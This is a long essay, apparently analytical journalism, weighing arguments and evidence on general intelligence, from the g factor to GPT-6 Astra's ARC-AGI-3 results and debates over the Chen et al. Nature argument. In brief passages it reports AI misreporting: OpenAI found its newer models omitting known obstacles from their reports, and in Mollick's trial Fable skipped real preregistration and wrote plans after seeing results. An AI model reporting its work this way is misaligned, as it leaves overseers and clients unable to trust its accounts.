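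That conclusion depends on treating all eight rules as equally likely. Suppose instead that "all 1" and "all 0" each have a probability of 0.4 and the other six rules share the remaining 0.2 equally. After a learner sees two 1s, the probability that C is also 1 is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.033), or about 92 per cent. A learner that expects labels to stay the same now does much better than one that expects them to change. This built-in expectation that labels stay the same is an inductive bias, and it helps here because it matches the world.

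The theorem rules out a learner that does better than chance on average when every conceivable rule counts equally, but a learner could still do well on thousands of tasks that share some structure. Real tasks share a lot of it. For example, objects persist when nobody is looking, and changing one pixel rarely turns a picture of a cat into a picture of something else. Hassabis allowed for some specialisation to the problems being learned, but a learner biased towards a world with persistent objects and stable causes could still learn a great many tasks.

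Goldfeder and colleagues add their own version of the argument, based on energy. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This is a fair objection to the idea that a system could master everything computable, but for a large finite set of tasks it assumes that skills can't be shared. Suppose a learner has 100 units of effort, and each of 50 tasks would take 10 units to learn separately. It could learn ten of them. But if 9 of the 10 units for each task go on the same basic skills, such as reading and arithmetic, the learner needs those 9 units only once, plus 1 unit per task, so it can learn all fifty with 59 units. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that related tasks can help one another in training, but warn that conflicting tasks can also interfere, so the balance has to be found by experiment.

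### Counting the possible tasks

LeCun's side also relies on the sheer number of possible problems. An input of *n* bits (zeros or ones) can take 2^*n* different values. A yes/no function assigns an answer to each of them, so there are 2^(2^*n*) such functions. If *n* is 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs and

2^1024 ≈ 1.8 × 10^308

functions, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these functions have no pattern. There are fewer than 2^501 descriptions of 500 bits or less, so such descriptions cover fewer than one in 10^157 of the functions. For most of the rest, there is no way to specify the function that is much shorter than listing all 1,024 answers.

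Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible functions, but the same is true of every machine. A function of ten bits is easy to store as a table, but a table for 100 bits would need about 10^30 entries, which no computer could hold. The same limit applies to Magnus Carlsen and the best chess program, so it can't show that humans are unusually specialised.

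Being unable to compute a patternless function is not much of a failing. Such functions are useful only as a source of random numbers, and they contain nothing to understand. They outnumber all other functions by more than a hundred orders of magnitude, so we learn very little about competence in medicine, law or carpentry by counting the functions a mind can compute.

Neither piece of mathematics shows that human intelligence is general, though. People are bad at some tasks that have plenty of structure, such as predicting how proteins fold. LeCun's case rests on examples like that, and the way to test it is to list structured tasks and see how many of them people can learn.

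### The g factor in people

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, to describe differences between people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. He proposed that a single underlying variable, *g*, accounts for it.

One common way to extract such a factor is principal component analysis. The analyst rescales every test to the same average and spread, calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, and looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this sum accounts for

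(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

of the total variance. Four tests with correlations of 0.4 give (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4, or 55 per cent. With no correlation at all, the figure would be 25 per cent. In people it is usually 40 to 60 per cent, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

The general factor of intelligence, *g*, is a robust finding. Krakauer cites research in which independently built sets of tests gave *g* scores that correlated above 0.95 with one another. *g* also predicts education, job performance and health.

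The general factor in test scores, *g*, need not correspond to a single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise from many overlapping processes. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50 = 0.5. Every pair of tests will then correlate positively, and factor analysis will produce a strong general factor, although no process is general. Others have proposed that abilities help one another to develop in childhood, which would also produce a general factor. On these accounts, *g* summarises a person's abilities without causing them.

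Even if *g* were a single thing, it wouldn't settle LeCun's question. If everyone had exactly the same enormous range of abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and hence no *g*. Conversely, if a hundred computers could play only chess, draughts and Go, and some had faster processors than others, the fast ones would win at all three games. Their scores would correlate, producing a strong general factor despite their very narrow range of abilities.

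### A general factor among AI models

Krakauer looked for such a factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42 per cent of the cells in his table have a score, mainly because developers stop reporting old benchmarks when new ones appear.

All 28 pairwise correlations between the eight benchmarks with enough overlap were positive, with an average of 0.82. He then took the 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor, which he calls *G*, accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, well above the human figure. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found about 66 per cent across 591 models.

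Part of that 90 per cent comes from the calendar. Later models are better at nearly everything, so pooling several years of them makes all the benchmarks rise together. Krakauer estimated the trend over time for each benchmark and subtracted it, and *G* still accounted for 77 per cent. He also analysed models released around the same time, both on the core five and on a set of four that leaves out advanced science:

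| Release period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | not calculated |

He attributes the rise to a period when every laboratory used the same method of building larger networks and training them on more data. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as some developers built models that reason at length and others tuned theirs for code or tools.

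The samples are too small to support much of this story. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the strongest factor still accounted for nearly 60 per cent or more of the variance about one time in twenty. The real factor was clearly stronger than that in both middle periods, so it probably isn't due to chance. With only seven models in each period, it is much less certain that the factor really fell from 92 to 77 per cent. The 64 per cent for the last period comes from four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't test it statistically.

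The correlations may also have fallen because models were getting closer to the maximum scores. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two middle periods. Near the maximum, the differences between models shrink and random errors matter more, which lowers the correlations even without any specialisation.

After Krakauer removed *G* from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He reads this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But most of that average results from the way *G* was removed. Because all five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in *G*, removing it forces each model's five leftover scores to add up to roughly zero, and if those scores vary by similar amounts, their correlations must average −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative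 than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science (+0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (+0.53), while school arithmetic and advanced science correlated negatively (−0.80).

That looks like a second factor, which would separate difficult reasoning from routine execution. His statistical test didn't confirm one, but it couldn't have done so on the five benchmarks. The sizes of the factors must add up to 5, and *G* accounted for 4.5. That left only 0.5 for a second factor, which needed about 1.5 to pass the test.

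Krakauer concludes that AI is heading towards a wider variety of abilities rather than towards AGI, and suggests studying the "dimension of intelligence" instead. That conclusion follows only if AGI means one dominant factor. Under the definitions that developers and most researchers use, a machine becomes more general by doing more kinds of task well. The models in his table improved on all five benchmarks while *G* fell.

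His remarks about tools matter more for the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. He compares testing a modern model without its search engine and code interpreter to testing a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. He argues that most of what makes human thinking distinctive, including mathematics and science, came from tools and institutions after the brain had stopped changing much. LeCun's example of a poor chess player is a person working without tools, whereas Hassabis's example of the 747's inventor had drawing boards, wind tunnels and several thousand colleagues.

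## The systems put forward as examples

People have proposed machines as examples of general intelligence since the 1950s. Four of those machines are now only of historical interest, but the reasons for rejecting them still help in judging the latest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Earlier candidates, from 1957 to 2023

The General Problem Solver compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for a move that would reduce it. With this one method it could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. But a person had to supply the possible moves and the differences each one reduced, and working those out is often the hard part. The program also got stuck on larger problems, because the number of possible sequences of moves grew too fast.

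DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its successor MuZero (2019) learned the same games without being given the rules, as well as 57 Atari video games. Both played board games far better than any human. The training method was fairly general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess couldn't play Go. AlphaZero also needed tens of millions of practice games to learn chess, which would count heavily against it on Chollet's measure.

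DeepMind's Gato (2022) used one network with a single set of weights for 604 tasks. It could caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. But it learned mainly by imitating recordings of experts, and it usually needed further training before it could perform a new task.

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research described GPT-4 as an early but incomplete version of AGI. They gave it problems that its training text was unlikely to contain, such as writing code that draws a unicorn, and it did well on many of them. They also found that it was bad at planning and had no lasting memory. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because the team had used an early version of GPT-4 that was never released. Microsoft was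 also the biggest investor in OpenAI, which made GPT-4.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra is a language model that can also operate a computer, for example to fill in forms, update records, or install and test software. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people looking back in a couple of years might decide AGI was created around this time, and perhaps with this model. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

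Huang also wrote in the post that "400K GPUs" were coming online next, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. Nvidia sells these chips to AI companies, so he had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. Business Standard reports that he had also said in March, six months before anyone could use Astra, that AGI had effectively arrived.

OpenAI made no formal claim to have built AGI. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned", while the larger claim comes from Brockman's remarks. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads those remarks as a claim about history and compares Astra to the first smartphone, which began an era without having every feature of later phones. On that reading, Brockman could be right even if Astra isn't an AGI, but his claim is too vague to test today.

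Astra's launch results were impressive. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI also credits it with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Brockman stressed computer use and a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system learns something unfamiliar. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games, each with several levels. A model receives each frame of the game as text and chooses an action, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to try actions to see what they do, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving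 patrols. The games assume only very basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, so schooling shouldn't help much.

ARC Prize scores models on whether they finish and on how many actions they need compared with people. A program that finished after thousands of random moves would get little credit. This makes the benchmark a rough test of Chollet's idea of intelligence, with the number of actions used as a proxy for experience.

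Earlier models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, reached 7.8 per cent.

### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's score depends on its harness, the software around the model that controls what information it keeps between moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol kept a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

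OpenAI's version keeps the private reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

In September ARC Prize ran Astra both ways on a set of games that it doesn't publish. It calls the second set-up the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others:

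| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better when it reasoned hard before each move if the harness discarded its reasoning, but effort made almost no difference with the adapter. The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the adapter added 61.5 points even though a model with its reasoning turned off should have little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain presumably came from the way the adapter keeps the record of earlier moves. The adapter runs cost between $17,332 and $23,457 each, compared with between $26,098 and $49,791 for the Standard runs.

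Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports independent researchers' warning that Astra's records rely on "heavy prompt optimization". That doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 result very well, because the two settings concern memory and OpenAI says they don't specifically target the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects more convincingly that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while what OpenAI sells is a model. But the adapter uses documented features that any developer can turn on, as TNW acknowledges, so a customer can assemble much the same system. The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models either, since Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level.

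The right score depends on the comparison. Astra and Sol should be compared on the Standard harness, where they scored 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, which mixes the two harnesses and exaggerates an already very large improvement. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago when they play a game. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where it has to decide for itself what to write down.

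### Astra compared with people

Before the benchmark launched, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

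Once the best models understand how a game works, they generally finish it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because it thought an AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration. Astra planned several moves ahead using compact notes in a shorthand it invented, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

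ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean that each person can. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. If that is right, even Astra's Standard score may be better than a typical person's. However, OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, and it published the estimate next to results on the public games, not the unpublished ones.

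Astra's efficiency is also limited to the number of actions it takes. Its best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and at that rate the same money would have paid for people to attempt about 1,470 games.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn every skill people can, as efficiently as they do. The benchmark tests only a small part of that ability. Its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, whereas much of ordinary life is messier and has no clear signal of success. ARC Prize therefore calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports.

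ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after a machine did well. Its approach is still awkward for believers in AGI, since each solved benchmark leads to a harder one. A natural place to stop would be when nobody can find a task that ordinary people learn easily and machines don't.

### Objections from other researchers

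Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute a claim that Astra can learn any skill a person can, but not a claim that it outperforms people at most valuable work. Walsh also objected that ARC-AGI-3 measures only how well a system reasons about and adapts to new problems, and that a single test for AGI may never exist. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra is an AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

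Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks that nobody has a stable enough definition of AGI to judge Astra by. When told a system is "smarter than humans", she asks which humans, at what tasks, and with what tools. These are good questions, and Brockman didn't answer them. But her argument is a better reason to withhold judgement than to say "no", and it doesn't apply to someone who lists the tasks and conditions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to share some of her doubts, since he recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

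Other critics distrust the reported results. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five results had changed after publication. One was Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that results often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should state what they changed.

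The complaint matters less for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran that test itself. The published post gave a higher score than the 98.6 per cent in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists, but the change may be innocent. ARC Prize measured 98.6 per cent at maximum effort and 99.9 per cent at high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort level, so it may simply have switched to the higher result. Reporting only the best score is generous, but ARC Prize's lowest adapter score was still 96.7 per cent.

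Astra's large improvement on unfamiliar games did not carry over to independent tests of ordinary work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra's rating fell by roughly 80 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. A model rated 80 points below another should win about 39 per cent of comparisons between them, since 1/(1 + 10^(80/400)) ≈ 0.39.

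Artificial Analysis then changed the tasks in its index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) lists version 5 scores of 57 for Astra and 49 for Fable 5.1, so Astra went from five points behind to eight ahead. This shows how much a claim about general ability depends on the choice of tasks.

### The models of November 2026

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models released that month by three companies, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertised its model as "a new standard for professional work", a more modest slogan than Brockman's in September.

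The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick came closest to calling one of them AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and he judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. The definition leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people. He admits that it also leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

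Mollick asked Fable to find an open question in entrepreneurship research, register its methods in advance, collect the data and write a paper. Fable estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. He thought the design was clever and ahead of what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't really register the study, and wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project, and no human has fully checked the findings.

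He also had it rebuild a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but dull, and its second was childish. Fable fixed both problems within minutes of his complaints but identified neither on its own. These are one person's trials with no fixed scoring, so they don't establish how often such results occur. They do suggest that the remaining weakness is more in judging the quality of the work than in carrying it out.

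### Long and open-ended work

OpenAI has measured something similar among its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents, which are models that write and run programs over many steps, finish research tasks without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

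The agents improved greatly in seven months, but they still need help with, or fail at, about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. Their success also varies a lot with the kind of work. They succeed alone 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI concludes that humans are still central to its research.

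Longer projects are harder because mistakes accumulate. If a project needed three consecutive tasks of 4 to 8 hours, each with an independent 35 per cent chance of success, an agent working alone would complete all three about 4 per cent of the time. The real figure could be higher because agents can sometimes notice a failure and try again, but a project lasting months contains far more than three such tasks.

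Research also requires deciding what would count as a convincing answer, and a success rate on separate tasks doesn't measure that ability. The 182-page paper that Fable wrote for Mollick had a clever design, but Fable never narrowed its many analyses to those worth keeping.

### Memory, reliability and physical tasks

Astra learned new games quickly, but what it learned was in that session's notes and messages, since using a model doesn't normally change its weights. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin, and anything later has to reach it as text. Developers are working around this. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when its working memory fills up and search its earlier messages. That may be enough for a long software project, but it is less clear that notes can replace the practice by which an apprentice gets better at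 a trade. Astra's score fell without its retained record, which shows how much depends on keeping the right text.

Reliability has improved but remains a problem. On a test of questions about spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model would need to be right about 91 per cent of the time to get that score, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. An error rate of 9 per cent would still be high for an analyst whose client will act on the answer.

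Artificial Analysis also found that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51 per cent, down from Sol's 92. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Astra's successor has a related fault. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such omissions make an assistant's failures much harder for a manager to deal with.

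AI is further behind at physical work. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That is useful, but this is a single kind of factory task, and one failure in every 25 attempts would be a lot for a person. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is also a different system from the language models above, so its result doesn't show that one machine can both prove theorems and load a dishwasher.

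### The five definitions applied

The table below applies the five definitions to GPT-6 Astra and its November successor. The verdict under the definition in OpenAI's charter is a judgement based on samples of work, because nobody has tested a model on most of the work in the economy.

| Definition | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reward across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not measured | Legg and Hutter's score is impossible to calculate exactly and has no pass mark |
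| Efficiency at gaining new skills (Chollet) | Not measured beyond one kind of task | ARC Prize found fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but only in closed games with fixed rules |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | OpenAI's agents complete 35% of 4-to-8-hour research tasks alone; Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows |
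| Depth crossed with breadth (Google DeepMind) | Emerging level met; Competent level and above not measured | Morris and colleagues already rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI; higher levels need comparisons with skilled adults on most tasks |
| Full marks in ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met | Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks for avoiding hallucinations, and TNW reports a 51% hallucination rate for Astra |

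## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that the LLMs of the time were already AGI, based on what the models could do. Several critics replied that behaviour alone, however good, can't establish intelligence.

### The argument from behaviour

Their argument can be set out like this:

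1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. People attribute it to one another from behaviour, because it best explains what others say and do.
3. The same standard of evidence should apply to machines.
4. Present LLMs behave comparably.
5. Therefore present LLMs have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They assume the first premise, and call LeCun's view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent but "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The second premise describes an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. For example, people judge whether a colleague understands tax law by listening to her advice and seeing whether it works, without examining her brain, and their confidence grows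 with each case.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use:

| Tier | Evidence | Do they say LLMs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
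| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | No, but few humans meet it either |

They also say that a generally intelligent system needn't be perfect, master every subject, work as a human mind does or surpass people, and that it doesn't need a body or goals of its own.

Comparing a model with one person makes the standard easier to meet, since no individual is good at everything. A commenter on the Leiter Reports philosophy blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* complained that this lowers the standard when it suits the argument, because models have far more data, memory and energy than any person. A correct answer is still correct if it took more resources to produce. But the comparison is also generous to models because it overlooks the ability to learn, which is part of why people call someone generally intelligent. An accountant who knows no chemistry could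 spend a year learning some, whereas a model may already know both subjects but retain nothing from a year of work.

### The Turing test of 2025

Some evidence for the lowest tier comes from an experiment at the same university. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. (Benjamin Bergen ran this study, whereas Leon Bergen co-wrote the Nature article.) In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

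Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short replies and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
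|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

This 2025 test was harder than the one in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), because interrogators could compare a human and a machine directly. In the earlier test, each interrogator talked to only one partner. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, and real humans 67 per cent of the time.

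If interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it 73 per cent of the time, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73 per cent of the time.

Interrogators were right in 64 per cent of games against GPT-4.5 without the persona, so even that version fulfils Turing's prediction that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. ELIZA, which uses simple rules to rephrase what people type, misses that figure by only seven percentage points, so the figure is a low bar for intelligence.

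The conversations explain why. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They often based their verdicts on style, such as a typo. A witness's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that it was human, so a model had to keep much of its knowledge out of its answers. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence. Playing a bored teenager on request takes some flexibility, but Chen and colleagues' case depends much more on the expert tier.

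### The main objections and their replies

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, some of which concern evidence and others the meaning of the word "intelligence".

The best-known objection is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them and so must fail on truly new problems. This prediction can be tested, and every success on a new problem counts against it, but it is hard to decide which problems count as new. One commenter on Leiter Reports argued that LLMs only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen, although he thought most human work, including science, is also interpolation. Another replied that interpolation is hard to define for inputs with many features. Suppose a new input has 100 independent features, each with a 95 per cent chance of falling within the range seen in training. The chance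 that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. By that measure, almost everything an LLM does goes beyond its training examples, so the objection needs a better definition of "new".

Critics also say that LLMs lack a world model. Chen and colleagues respond that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, for example if a glass fell onto a pillow instead of a stone floor. LLMs can make many such predictions. But this response defines a world model by behaviour, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that behaviour is enough.

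Chen and colleagues answer the objection about bodies by saying that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that paralysis didn't make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. Philosophers disagreed in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Will Conner pointed out that Hawking did have a body, and that the alien example appeals to intuitions about intelligence when the question is about general intelligence. Hawking also grew up able-bodied, so his case shows that someone can use intelligence with little movement, but not that he could have acquired it that way. Daniel Story pointed out that if general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans do, and some of those involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues can't consistently call it a human bias to require those tasks. They could fix this by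 listing the tasks they mean.

LLMs mostly act only when somebody gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They would still call such a system intelligent. Conner thinks it at least plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. The oracle seems intelligent, but it couldn't run a shop unless someone else kept noticing what needed doing and asking about it. It also wouldn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires highly autonomous systems.

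On hallucination, they reply that people also confidently assert false memories. This shows that error doesn't rule out intelligence. However, another Daily Nous commenter observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, while he thought an LLM's errors were unpredictable. This disagreement doesn't need a philosophical answer, because researchers can measure how well a model judges its own reliability.

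The last of these objections is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while LLMs need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. Their answer holds if intelligence is skill, but not if it is efficiency at acquiring new skills, as Chollet defines it. The difference would matter in practice if the rules of chess changed, because the faster learner would probably adapt first.

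### Critics who look for more than behaviour

The philosopher Edward Feser, who works in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, defines intelligence as the ability to grasp abstract concepts, combine them into judgements and reason from one judgement to another. On this view, a machine that only behaves as if it grasped concepts is simulating intelligence, much as a computer can simulate a storm without getting anything wet. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* likewise describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. Under these definitions, intelligent behaviour does not by itself amount to intelligence. But they leave open how to tell whether someone else has the inner state, and with other people behaviour is most of the evidence.

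In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and machines. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, but Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box, because engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. He thinks this principle is enough to explain their behaviour without adding intelligence to the explanation. In his view, establishing AGI would take evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

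No machine that worked according to its design could meet that condition. People couldn't meet it either if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, and it would be odd if that discovery showed that nobody had been intelligent. Explanations at different levels needn't compete. The movement of electrons fully explains why a chess program castled, but it is also true that the program castled because the alternatives lost a rook. "Token prediction" describes what developers train a network to do, not how it succeeds. Vannacci accepts that the internal steps are hard to retrace, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". The obvious way to find out how these networks succeed is to look for evidence inside them.

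The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing under the Daily Nous article, has a better version of the asymmetry. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence, including what produced the behaviour. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if they know that a large industry makes convincing fake apples. Similarly, knowing that an answer came from a human with a normal brain who did not look it up on a phone helps us judge whether the answer shows intelligence.

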